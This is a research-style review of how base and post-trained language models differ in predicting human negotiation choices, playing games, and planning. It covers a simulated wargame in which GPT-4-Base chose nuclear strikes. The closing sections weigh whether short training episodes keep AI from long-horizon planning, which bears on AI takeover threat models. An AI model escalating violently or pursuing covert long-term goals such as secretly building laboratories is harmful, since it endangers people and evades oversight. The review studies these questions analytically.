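|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | $10 | 70 points |
| Model B | 30% | $3 | None |

Model A plays better than Model B but predicts very poorly, whereas Model B predicts well. Real models can resemble Model A. In a one-offer game of this kind, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT accepted as little as $1 in all 100 runs, and that every model tested except DeepSeek would accept less than people do. This can also happen over many rounds. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 29% with changing partners, while Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions.

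Prediction matters more to Alice, because she can't work out what an offer will earn without knowing how people respond. If 90% of people would accept $40, that offer earns her $54 on average, while offering $10 earns her $27. But she also has to compare the offers and choose the best, and a base model that continues a transcript will tend to write the offer a typical Alice would make. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) similarly warns that base models are not agents in the way instruction-tuned models are, and uses them to simulate people.

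### Predicting 10,050 human decisions

The largest comparison of base and tuned models on negotiation, by Shapira and colleagues, tested how well the models predicted what real people did in four kinds of game. It covered 120 base-tuned pairs from 23 model families, with models ranging from 0.1 to 72 billion parameters.

In bargaining, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that can lose value each round, and the person accepts or rejects offers. In persuasion, the person is a buyer who hears a seller's pitch in each of 20 rounds. The seller profits from every sale, so the buyer has to judge the pitch by the seller's record. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller propose prices for one item, and the person can accept, reject or deal with someone else. There are two matrix games. One is the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if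 neither betrays than if both do. In the other, the players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. Each matrix game lasts ten rounds.

Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and the exchange so far, and used its normalised probabilities for the permitted answers as its forecast. They then correlated the forecasts with what people did. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means the model tended to give acceptance a higher probability where people were more likely to refuse. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

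Besides applying the 80% filter on decision-token mass, the study excluded a pair of models from a game family if both had correlations below 0.3.

| Game family | Human decisions | Base model better | Tuned model better | Pairs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 | 41 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 | 84 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 | 94 |
| Matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 | 26 |
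| **Total** | **10,050** | **213** | **22** | **245** |

The base models won 213 of 235 comparisons. Their lead also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with 14 billion or more.

Win counts don't show how good the forecasts were. These are the correlations for three of the pairs, with the base model first:

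| Pair | Bargaining | Negotiation | Matrix games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45, −0.03 | 0.35, −0.02 | 0.41, −0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.42, 0.11 | 0.28, 0.06 | 0.49, 0.40 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.44, −0.14 | 0.30, 0.04 | 0.48, 0.16 |

Even the base models' forecasts are rough, since a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in people's decisions. A tuned model's forecasts may still be useful when they are less accurate than the base model's. In bargaining, the correlation between Llama 3 70B's forecasts and people's decisions was 0.35 before tuning and −0.36 after it. The tuned model's forecasts, if reversed, would have predicted those decisions about as well as the base model's did.

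Overconfidence may also have lowered the tuned models' correlations. If people accept one offer 60% of the time and another 90% of the time, a model that predicts nearly 100% acceptance for both misses the difference. Making the tuned models' probabilities less extreme before computing the correlations would show how much of the gap comes from overconfidence.

### What the filters and the format did

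The two filters removed 245 of 480 possible comparisons and raised the base models' win rate from 79% (380 to 100) to 91%.

The correlation filter had its largest effect in persuasion. With only the mass filter, the base models won 35 to 17. Requiring at least one model to reach a correlation of 0.3 then removed 16 pairs, 13 of which the tuned model had won. The filter makes sense because a comparison between two poor predictors means little, but the 32 to 4 result depends heavily on it.

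The mass filter affected the results for both kinds of model. In persuasion, each of the 11 tuned Gemma models put an average of 25% or less of its probability on the permitted answers, while its base version put about 70% or more there. Dropping those pairs was fair, but it means the persuasion result provides almost no evidence about Gemma.

Differences in format probably explain some of the base models' lead over the tuned models. When each base model was given plain text and each tuned model its chat template, the base models won by 9.7 to 1. When Shapira and colleagues gave both models the same format, the ratio was 5.0 to 1 in plain text and 5.3 to 1 in the chat template, which the base models' pretraining wasn't designed for. Even with the same format, the base models won about five comparisons in six.

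The study also tested reworded prompts for bargaining and negotiation. Across the ten wordings that gave enough usable pairs, the base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Four other wordings gave too few pairs. Two of them ended with "Answer:" or just "I" instead of a half-written data record, and the base models' decision-token mass fell below 10%. The third ended with "The decision is:" and did slightly better, and the fourth left out the dialogue. The study can't show whether the base models would predict better in looser formats, because they mostly didn't give a permitted answer.

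### Where tuned models predict better

The tuned models did better when there was no history to read.

| Game family | Round one (base wins, tuned wins) | Later rounds (base wins, tuned wins) |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32, 61 | 82, 4 |
| Negotiation | 33, 39 | 56, 1 |
| Persuasion | 23, 30 | 31, 8 |

Only bargaining shows a round-one lead too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the change after round one is clear in all three.

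Shapira and colleagues then tried two tasks with no earlier rounds. In 2,416 matrix games that people played once, with about 93,000 decisions, the tuned models won 57 to 14 and were ahead in all 12 types of game. The other task was 1,001 choices between lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) against an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). The tuned models won this one 62 to 28.

The one-shot result conflicts with an appendix table that lists each model's correlation with people's choices in these games. Every value is between −0.13 and 0.16, so the 0.3 filter should have removed every pair, but 71 remained. Either the table and the win count come from different calculations, or one of them is wrong. The 57 to 14 score deserves less confidence until someone resolves this.

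The lottery result varies by model family. Tuning helped all eight Llama models, in one case raising the correlation from 0.19 to 0.67. But among the 16 Qwen pairs with at least 7 billion parameters, the base model predicted better in 12 and tied in two. This may be because Qwen's base models were already trained on many questions with answers, so they could do the task without further tuning. If so, the tuned models' lead on lotteries may come more from following the question better than from learning how people ought to choose.

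### Has tuning made the models too proper?

Shapira and colleagues think tuning moves a model from describing what people do toward describing what they should do. Human raters prefer cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers. In long games, people bluff and take revenge, so a model that has learned the raters' preferences will predict their moves badly. In simple games, people play closer to textbook strategy, so the tuned model predicts them well.

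The argument has a mathematical side. In a standard form of preference tuning, the best possible tuned model gives an answer *x* the probability

*π\*(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)*

Here *π₀(x)* is the base model's probability, *r(x)* is the reward for the answer, and *β* sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to the base. Suppose the base model gives "accept" 30% and "reject" 70%, raters score accepting one point higher, and *β* is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of accepting by *e*², or about 7.4, which raises the probability of accepting to 76%. Answers that raters dislike become rare even if people often give them.

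However, a fixed lean toward accepting can't fully explain this change. It would leave the forecasts in the same order, so it could weaken the correlation but would hardly reverse it. For the correlation to go from 0.35 to −0.36, tuning must have changed which offers the model treats as acceptable.

Some direct evidence supports the textbook part of the explanation. For the one-shot games, Shapira and colleagues calculated how often each player would choose each option in a Nash equilibrium. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with these predictions. The tuned models averaged 0.41 and the base models 0.28, and the tuned model was closer to the predictions in 59 of 76 pairs.

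But textbook behaviour can be the opposite of what raters would approve. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the Nash equilibrium is to betray, while raters would presumably approve of cooperating. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) examined Llama 3 8B on this game by reading which answer each layer of the network favoured. By the end, the base model favoured cooperation almost entirely. The instruction-tuned version also favoured cooperation at first but moved back toward betrayal in its last layer, so it ended closer to the Nash equilibrium than the base model did.

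Tuning also doesn't seem to push all models toward the same norms. *Whose Norms?* (2026) looked at cases where a person's preferences conflict with the local culture. Instruction tuning made Llama more likely to side with the person, but made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to side with the culture.

The base models still won by 105 to 3 when the prompt asked what a participant had decided, and by 100 to 6 when it described the player as selfish. This suggests that the tuned models didn't lose just because they were saying what they would do themselves. If that were the reason, asking for a prediction should have helped them.

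Base models learned to continue patterns, which could explain part of the result more simply. In persuasion and the matrix games, the prompt includes the person's own earlier choices, and people often repeat themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, the tuned models were ahead by 20 to 12 in the first three rounds and behind by 93 to 23 in the next four. Pattern continuation and an explanation based on reciprocity and revenge fit these scores equally well. A rule that always predicts the person's previous choice would be a useful baseline. Bargaining needs a different explanation because the game ends when someone accepts, so every earlier answer the person gave was a rejection.

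### What the prediction study leaves open

The people in these experiments played against language models. In the first three game families, their opponent had a human name and nobody told them it was a model. In the matrix games, they knew they might face a machine, and their opponents followed strategies taken from GPT-4. Their choices may therefore be typical, but they were responding to a language model's offers and arguments. People bargaining with each other would produce different histories, and the base models' lead might be larger or smaller on those.

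The decisions were also simple choices between two options, or three in negotiation, where the scoring treated rejecting an offer and going elsewhere as the same choice. None of the 10,050 decisions involved choosing what to propose or how to justify it, which is much of negotiation.

Some of the pairs are doubtful matches. For example, CodeLlama-Python, which is specialised in one programming language, is paired with the general CodeLlama-Instruct. The pairs are also not independent, because 32 of the 120 are Qwen models and several share the same base or tuned model. Shapira and colleagues put the odds that the overall result is due to chance at less than one in 10⁴⁰. They treat every comparison as independent evidence, so that figure is far too small, though a result this lopsided would survive a more careful calculation.

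### GPT-4-Base in a simulated conflict

Fewer studies cover how base models play. An early and widely noticed one is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In its wargame, eight copies of a model each led an invented country for 14 days. Each day, every copy wrote its private reasoning and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences before the next day began.

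The table shows the percentage of all actions in each category for the version of the game that began without a crisis. The last row shows the percentages expected from picking actions at random from the list.

| Model | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.03 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
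| GPT-3.5 | 11.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 11.6 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Random picks | 22.2 | 14.8 | 7.4 |

GPT-4-Base launched nuclear strikes at least 30 times as often as any tuned model. Because the model had no training in safety or in following instructions, Rivera and colleagues had expected something like this and reported its results separately. They took the gap as a sign of how much that training matters.

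Two of the 27 actions are nuclear, so picking at random would have produced about as many strikes as GPT-4-Base did. The number of strikes therefore doesn't show that a model trained only on human writing is warlike. Its choices weren't fully random, though, because it chose the other violent actions much less often than chance. It chose each nuclear option about two and a half times as often as the average violent one. The nuclear options come last in the published list of actions, and a model may favour whatever it read last. It may also have learned from fiction that nuclear weapons tend to be used in stories that include them.

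If GPT-4-Base used nuclear strikes strategically, their frequency should vary with the situation. Rivera and colleagues also ran versions of the game that began with an invasion or a cyberattack. Nuclear strikes made up 7.1% and 6.7% of the model's actions in those versions, almost the same as without a crisis. The model became more violent as each game went on. It may have been responding to events, but countries could also acquire nuclear weapons during the game, and a text full of attacks makes the model more likely to write another attack next.

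GPT-4-Base's private reasoning makes it even harder to interpret its actions as strategic. Some entries are plausible continuations of an odd document, but not plans. Before one full nuclear attack, the model wrote, "I just want to have peace in the world." In another case, it copied out the prompt's description of what the reasoning field should contain. In others, it wrote "N/A", the opening text of *Star Wars*, or a message addressed to Morpheus, a character in *The Matrix*.

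Rivera and colleagues wrote the prompt for a chat model, with instructions and a required data format. They also left out the record of past actions to fit GPT-4-Base's shorter context. They found that this omission made little difference to the tuned models, but they didn't check its effect on the base model. A fairer test would show the base model several sensible turns first, shuffle the list of actions, and compare its choices with random ones. The result shows that an unprepared base model is unsafe to put in charge of anything, but it is very weak evidence about what strategy GPT-4-Base had learned.

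### Playing for points

Base models have done better than their tuned versions in games that reward unpredictability. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions of it on rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek. Each model played against a program that could read its probabilities and always chose the best reply to the model's most likely move.

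At 70 billion parameters, the base model escaped the seeker 75.5% of the time, while the tuned models escaped between 31% and 53% of the time. In rock-paper-scissors, all the models lost more rounds than they won, but the base model lost by the smallest margin. The tuned models often gave nearly all the probability to one move, especially after a win or a tie, so the opposing program could easily beat them.

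This is an advantage, and bluffing in a negotiation also depends on being hard to predict. But being unpredictable takes no skill, since a player who chose by rolling a fair die would escape the seeker about 86% of the time, more often than any of the models did.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison on repeated games. It covers seven lines of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, including Olmo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each line had a base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version with further preference training or reinforcement learning. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds.

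In one game, each of three players has one point and can keep it or put it into a shared pot. Every point in the pot gives 0.6 points to each player. If all three contribute, each earns 1.8, and if nobody does, each keeps 1. But a player who keeps the point while the other two contribute earns 2.2. In a single round, a player always earns more by keeping the point, whatever the others do.

The table shows how often the models cooperated in four of the games when they could see the last 40 rounds. The first percentage in each cell is for the payoffs most favourable to cooperation, and the second is for the least favourable.

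| Game | Base | After fine-tuning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute to a shared pot | 60, 57 | 43, 34 | 42, 31 |
| Pay to give others a benefit | 54, 54 | 16, 13 | 12, 9 |
| Volunteer when one volunteer is enough | 81, 70 | 52, 42 | 46, 34 |
| Join a project that needs enough members | 87, 87 | 81, 75 | 85, 76 |

The base models cooperated more in all four games, and in the first two they also earned more points on average. In those two games they cooperated about half the time, and that rate hardly changed with the payoffs. In the three-player example, each player would earn about 1.47 points per round at the base models' contribution rate, about 1.31 at the rate after further training, and 1.40 if everyone flipped a coin. Much of the base models' lead could therefore come from choosing almost at random in a game where random contributions help everyone. They did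 respond to the cost of volunteering, so their play wasn't entirely random.

Playing against copies also hides a weakness. A group of copies that cooperates unconditionally does well, but an opponent who never contributes could exploit it for all 200 rounds.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the prospect of future rounds changes the models' choices. They gave the models fixed records of past rounds and told them either that this was the final round or that there was a 99% chance of another. In a game about sharing a resource, the prospect of another round raised the base models' restraint by 6 points, compared with 14 points after fine-tuning and 25 after further training. In the shared-pot game, the base models didn't react, and the tuned models reacted only slightly and in opposite directions. Post-training therefore seems to make models more sensitive to future rounds in some games,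 though these base models are small and may have trouble using what they were told about the next round.

Showing the models more history had a similar effect. Seeing 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by about 1 point for the base models, 8 after fine-tuning and 11 after further training. Base models predict people better when they have a history to read, but the length of that history barely changes how much they cooperate on average. This is another reason not to treat a prediction score as a measure of how a model plays.

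### Base models that bargain for money

A search for tests from 2025 and 2026 in which a true base model bargains for a payoff found only SPIRAL. Before SPIRAL's training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 15.6% of its negotiation games and often gave invalid answers. Other studies may exist, but they are hard to find because "base" is also used for post-trained models. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports results for "Qwen3-8B (base)", but Qwen3-8B is the name of the post-trained model, and the pretrained model is called Qwen3-8B-Base. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) starts from an instruction-tuned Qwen3.

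The meaning of "base" is also unclear in an example from *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026). A "base model" had a target price of $209 for an item listed at $275. It opened at that price, which left no room to compromise, and then paid the full $275. If "base" here only means the model before the new training, the example may show the agreeableness of a chat model, and it can't count as evidence about learning from text alone.

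The evidence on negotiation is therefore much more about how well models predict a player's decisions than how well they negotiate. A fairly small experiment could fill this gap. Olmo 3 7B Base and its tuned versions could each play the buyer in the negotiation game that Shapira and colleagues used, with a few complete negotiations in the prompt and a program that accepts only valid prices. The tester would record how much each model saves and ask it at every step how likely the seller is to accept. This would show whether the models that predict the seller best also get the best price.

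## Judging what was learned from text alone

A base model that solves 40% of a set of Blocksworld problems may have learned to plan from ordinary text. It may also have seen the problems before, picked up the method from the prompt's examples, or trained on reasoning that a stronger model wrote. A low score is just as hard to interpret. The table lists four possible results, the main competing explanations for each, and a way to check them.

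| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model scores high | The model learned the skill from text | Recall of seen problems, learning from the prompt's examples, assistant-style training data | New and disguised problems, a different example, a checkpoint from before mid-training |
| The base model scores low | The model lacks the skill | Poor elicitation, or problems too long for a skill it has | Other formats, shorter problems, more attempts, questions about single steps |
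| Better prompting closes the gap with the post-trained model | Post-training mainly made an existing skill easier to bring out | The better prompt taught the task | An example from a different task |
| A gap remains | Post-training added skill | Practice on the test task, or a skill that prompting can't bring out | A task neither model has practised, training on the answer format alone |

### When a base model does well

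Small problems are easy to memorise. Three blocks have only 13 arrangements, which gives 156 problems with different start and finish arrangements, and the web could contain solutions to all of them. Ten blocks give more than 3 quadrillion problems, so a newly generated one was almost certainly not in the training data.

The model might still be using a general method from its training text, such as putting every block on the table and then building the towers. That would count as a skill learned from text if the model can apply the method to new problems.

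Changing the example in the prompt can show whether the example taught the model the method. It is harder to rule out assistant-style data as the source, because mid-training changes several things at once. Suppose Olmo 3 solved 15% of the problems before mid-training and 40% after it. The thinking traces in the mid-training data might explain the difference, but so might the extra maths and code. The 15% would be the safer estimate of what the model learned from ordinary text.

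### Disguised Blocksworld

Disguised problems keep the rules of Blocksworld but replace the names. The table shows how many of 600 problems each model solved in the tests by Valmeekam and colleagues and in their 2024 follow-up. The prompt included one example for the two GPT models and none for the other two.

| Model | Usual names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | 6 | 0 | 1 |
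| GPT-4 | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | – |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

Strange names make a problem harder to read, so the results don't show that Llama was almost entirely reciting. Valmeekam and colleagues tried to separate reciting from trouble with reading by telling GPT-4 how to translate the misleading words back. GPT-4 could solve about a third of the ordinary problems, so if it could translate and then plan, it should have solved nearly as many of the renamed ones. It solved 10%. Either GPT-4 had no general planning skill, or it couldn't combine translating and planning in one answer.

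*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld problems. A language model's success rate fell from 67.5% with no terms renamed to 40.0% with all of them renamed, even though the shortest solutions stayed the same length. The model never refused to answer, and the extra failures were malformed or illegal actions. This looks more like trouble following the rules in an unfamiliar vocabulary than like a failure to recall memorized solutions.

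Success on disguised problems also needs careful interpretation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro could recognise Blocksworld under its disguise. Corrêa and colleagues also found that it wrote much more reasoning on disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. A base model that has to write the plan immediately can't write out this reasoning first.

If a model scores about as well on planning problems after their wording is disguised, that is good evidence that it isn't recalling familiar wording. A much lower score is only weak evidence of recall. A better test of recall might use familiar words with new rules, such as a puzzle in which a gardener may move a pot only if the pots on both sides are empty. The words are easy to read, and the model is unlikely to have seen solutions.

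### When a base model does badly

A low score is stronger evidence that a model lacks a skill if the tester tried hard to get a high score. Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a base model can solve short Blocksworld problems. A model without the skill would score near zero 95% of the time, and a model with the skill might do so 60% of the time if the prompt is careless. A score near zero would then lower the tester's estimate only from 50% to 39%.

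If the tester has tried several formats and fixed the formatting errors, a skilled model might score near zero only 10% of the time. A near-zero score then lowers the probability that the model is skilled to about 10%. These percentages are invented, but GPT-3, BLOOM and the base version of GPT-4 got their near-zero scores in tests with little prompt work, which are closer to the careless case.

Evidence about single steps would help more than another score of zero. If the model does no better than chance at choosing between a useful action and a useless one, in several formats, it probably lacks the skill. If it usually prefers the useful action, as LLaMA-33B did when a search program used its probabilities, it has part of the skill and its written plans are failing for some other reason.

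### When the gap closes or remains

If a base model matches its post-trained version when given a better prompt, the post-trained model's earlier lead is weak evidence that post-training added planning skill. The main concern is that the base model may have learned some of that skill from the prompt, especially if the prompt contained dozens of solved problems.

A gap that remains after good prompting is harder to interpret. On function calling, for example, light fine-tuning closed most of a gap that examples in the prompt had hardly reduced, so a tester who tried only prompts might have thought the base models lacked a deep skill. The gap may also come from practice on the test task. This ambiguity is also why researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new skill or makes existing skill more reliable.

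Nobody knows exactly what text a web-trained model learned from. In 2026, two groups of researchers avoided this problem by writing all of their models' training text themselves.

### Models that had read only short plans

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men and colleagues invented crafting worlds in which a model combines materials to make a target item. A star elixir, for instance, needs a ruby matrix and a unicorn matrix, which the model must first make from other materials. The prompt lists the available materials but not the recipes, so the model must have learned the recipes in training. The tests used new combinations of familiar items.

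The researchers trained models from scratch on different mixtures of tasks. Short tasks took one to five steps, medium tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more. The table shows pass@8 as a percentage.

| Training text | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short tasks | 93.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| All short tasks and 5% of the medium ones | 93.8 | 51.9 | 1.3 |
| All short and medium tasks and 5% of the long ones | 91.3 | 47.3 | 11.5 |
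| All short and medium tasks and 50% of the long ones | 98.5 | 90.0 | 78.5 |

The model trained only on short tasks had learned the individual steps but almost never combined more than five of them. Adding a few medium-length examples made a large difference on medium tasks but little on the next length up. The exact figures are rough, though. In the third row, adding some long tasks seems to have hurt performance on medium tasks, which the model solved on 42% of attempts, compared with 88% for a model trained on short and medium tasks alone.

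In another experiment, Men and colleagues compared text that gave only the actions with text that also explained what each action needed and produced. The explanations raised success per attempt by 9 points on short tasks, 39 on medium and 46 on long. Human writing often leaves out such explanations. For example, recipes rarely include the reason for adding the onions first. Models may therefore learn less about planning from procedural text than the amount of it suggests.

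### How errors compound

Long plans are harder partly because each step is another chance to fail. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never repairs an error, it completes an *n*-step plan with probability *pⁿ*.

| Reliability per step | 8 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 66% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 92% | 82% | 61% |
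| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

A model that is right 95% of the time at each step fails most 20-step problems. A tester who sees only the 20-step score could badly underestimate what the model knows. Raising per-step accuracy from 95% to 99% more than doubles that score.

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a model is 99.9% reliable per step on half the problems and 90.1% reliable on the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it completes 55% of 20-step plans because its mistakes are concentrated in the harder problems. Correcting mistakes also helps: a model that starts at 95% and fixes half its mistakes in time has an effective reliability of 97.5% per step, so it completes about 60% of 20-step plans.

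Compounding errors can't explain why the model trained only on short tasks almost always failed on longer ones. It succeeded on 90% of its attempts at short tasks, which averaged about three steps. That suggests a reliability of about 96.5% per step, which would predict about 78% success on seven-step tasks. Even if every short task had taken only one step, the prediction would be 47%. The model actually solved medium tasks on 0.4% of attempts. It must have been missing something else, such as a way to keep track of several nested subgoals.

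A tester can use the same calculation on a web-trained base model. If the score on long problems falls about as fast as the formula predicts, the model can probably plan but makes too many mistakes. If the score falls much faster, it probably can't organise a plan of that length.

### Poor examples and three regions of post-training

Ordinary text contains both good and bad plans. To imitate this, Men and colleagues wrote up the same tasks in different styles. The good styles give the goal, then the reasoning about what is missing, then the action. One poor style involves picking materials straight from the list, and a printed example continues this way until it reaches the 20-step limit.

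With only good styles, the model succeeded on 79% of attempts, averaged over the three task lengths. When half the styles were poor, it succeeded on 68% of short tasks, 9% of medium ones and 0.9% of long ones. When two thirds were poor, it solved no long tasks.

They then tried two kinds of post-training. One was ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model only if it completed the whole task. In the other, a teacher model gave feedback on every token of the model's attempt. The table shows the success rate per attempt, averaged over the three lengths.

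| Poor styles in the training text | Before post-training | Reinforcement learning on short tasks | Reinforcement learning on long tasks | Teacher feedback on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 78.2 |
| Half | 26.1 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| Two thirds | 15.2 | 22.6 | 13.6 | 33.8 |

The paper divides such results into three regions. Post-training is *unnecessary* where every style the model has learned works about equally well, as in the first row. It is *effective* where some styles work better and the training can find them, as in the second. It is *unsupported* where a better style exists but the training method can't find it. In the third row, reinforcement learning failed to find one on long tasks because almost no attempt succeeded. Teacher feedback still worked there, so "unsupported" describes the combination of a model and a training method, not the model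 alone.

In the models with half poor styles, reinforcement learning on tasks of one to five steps raised pass@8 on long tasks to 18.3%, from at most 7.5%. That upper bound is eight times the earlier success rate of 0.94% per attempt, because each task counted as solved needs at least one success in its eight attempts. The training text had included good long plans, and practice on short tasks made the models more likely to use the same approach on long ones.

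Men and colleagues argue that a model with a near-zero pass@k on long tasks may still have learned solutions that it rarely produces. They warn against concluding from the original score of 0.9% that the model couldn't plan that far.

### An action the model rarely tries

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied a smaller decision whose right answer they could calculate exactly. A model has to open a locked chest with a key or a hammer. The key opens a normal chest 80% of the time. In 5% of games the lock has changed, and then the key never works and the hammer always does. A player whose key fails therefore can't be sure whether to try it again.

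Bayes' rule gives the probability that the lock has changed after *k* failures:

*π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)*

The chance that the lock is not normal is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19), or 21%, after one failure with the key, and 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.038), or 57%, after two. If the player has one attempt left after a single failure, the hammer has a 21% chance of working and the key 63% (a 79% chance that the lock is normal, times 80%). After two failures, the hammer has a 57% chance and the key 35%. The best player therefore tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

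The researchers trained small models on 9 million games in which the player switched to the hammer with the probability given by the formula, 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The base models switched 22% and 56% of the time. They had learned to copy how often the player switches rather than to choose the better tool. After reinforcement learning, they made the better choice more often in both cases, switching 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two.

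Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues next made early switching rare by filling most of the training text with a player who kept trying the key too long. When the text showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions made after two failures, reinforcement learning taught it in 9 of 10 runs that used small groups of attempts. When the text showed it in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, all 90 runs failed, and reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer.

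The 1-in-232 models could still learn to switch. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs succeeded. A tester who gave such a base model a few attempts would probably have seen no switching, and a standard run of reinforcement learning would have seemed to confirm that the model couldn't learn it.

The number of successful groups predicted which runs would work. A group is a set of attempts at the same problem, and a model can learn the switch from it only if at least one attempt uses the hammer and wins. A run with about 35 expected successful groups had an even chance of working.

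Suppose one attempt in 100 at a changed chest switches and wins. The standard run had 102,400 attempts, or 25,600 groups of four. About 1,280 of these groups would face a changed chest, and each would have a 3.9% chance of containing a winner, so about 50 would succeed. With groups of 256, only about 20 groups would face a changed chest, and about 18 would succeed. In the actual experiment with the more common switch, 9 of 10 runs worked with groups of four and 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

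Most runs learned to switch for either all nine tested obstacles or none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 points because it had generalized from its successes with other obstacles.

### From invented worlds to the web

Neither group's percentages should be assumed to apply to models trained on the web. The chest models have at most 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 tokens, and they were trained only on one kind of game. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say that the threshold of 35 successful groups is specific to their world and training method. The sudden, all-or-nothing learning may also depend on every obstacle in that world following the same pattern.

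A web-trained model may have learned from maths to check its work and from computer code to keep track of subgoals, so it might extend short plans to longer ones better than the crafting models did. It also rarely has to rely on short plans alone, because the web contains long ones. A Blocksworld prompt also states the rules, whereas the crafting models had to remember their recipes.

Poor examples may also do less damage in web text than in the invented worlds, because plans on the web often come with clues to their quality, such as the author's expertise or an angry reply. A prompt can include such clues to elicit a good plan, much as a chess prompt can name two grandmasters. The crafting prompts apparently didn't indicate whether a good or a poor style should follow. On the other hand, web text contains fewer complete records of how someone found a plan, so the invented worlds could make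 learning from text look easier than it is.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a real model family, Olmo 3 7B. Post-training made the model more likely to switch after one failure, though the final version switched less often when it strongly associated an obstacle with the obstacle's usual tool. But they presented the games as a chat, which probably put the base version at a disadvantage. Even the final version won only 60% of games with a normal lock, mostly because it gave invalid replies, so they couldn't repeat the reinforcement-learning experiment.

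The general findings are more likely to hold than the exact numbers. A network can learn each step and still fail to build a long plan, and a skill can appear too rarely to show up in a test but often enough for further training to reinforce it.

### How long the tests really are

Arguments about long-horizon planning usually concern months or years. Most tests of base models are much shorter.

| Task | Horizon |
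|---|---|
| Countdown with four numbers | 3 operations |
| The chest game | 4 to 7 moves |
| PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems | 2 to 16 actions |
| Long crafting tasks | 9 to 20 steps |
| Larger Blocksworld problems, of which o1-preview solved 24% | 20 to 40 actions |
| Repeated games between copies of a model | 200 rounds |
| Longest plan GPT-5 found in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues | 1,729 actions |

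In *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman count winning a chess game and designing a bridge as short-term goals. Their long-term examples are maximising a company's value over a decade and secretly building laboratories. By that standard, every test in the table is short-term, including the 1,729-action plan.

Counting steps also leaves out much of what makes planning difficult. GPT-5's longest plan was for a world with fixed rules, where each action has a known result. A ten-year business strategy might need fewer major decisions, but competitors respond, prices change and the planner may wait years to find out whether an early decision was wrong. A model could be excellent at 1,000-step puzzles and poor at running a company, or the other way round.

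### The short-episode argument, step by step

Barak and Edelman argue mainly about goals, but others apply similar reasoning to skill. That version of the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If reward comes only at the end of an episode, successful attempts become exponentially rarer as the episode gets longer.
2. Developers therefore train on short episodes.
3. Reward on short episodes teaches only what pays off within them.
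4. The model has no other source of long-horizon planning skill.
5. So the finished model can't plan over long horizons.

Base-model scores can weaken the fourth premise. If a base model solves long, new problems in a way that recall, examples and assistant-style data don't explain, it learned to plan from text. Brief further training could then make that skill more reliable, as it did for the crafting models first trained on a mixture of good and poor plans. The current evidence from real base models is too limited to refute the premise, but the crafting results show it can be false.

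A capable base model also makes the first premise less of an obstacle. If the model has learned enough from text to cut the risk of a fatal mistake from 10% per step to 1%, it finishes 61% of 50-step episodes instead of 0.5%. The expected reward still falls exponentially with episode length, but slowly enough for developers to train on much longer episodes.

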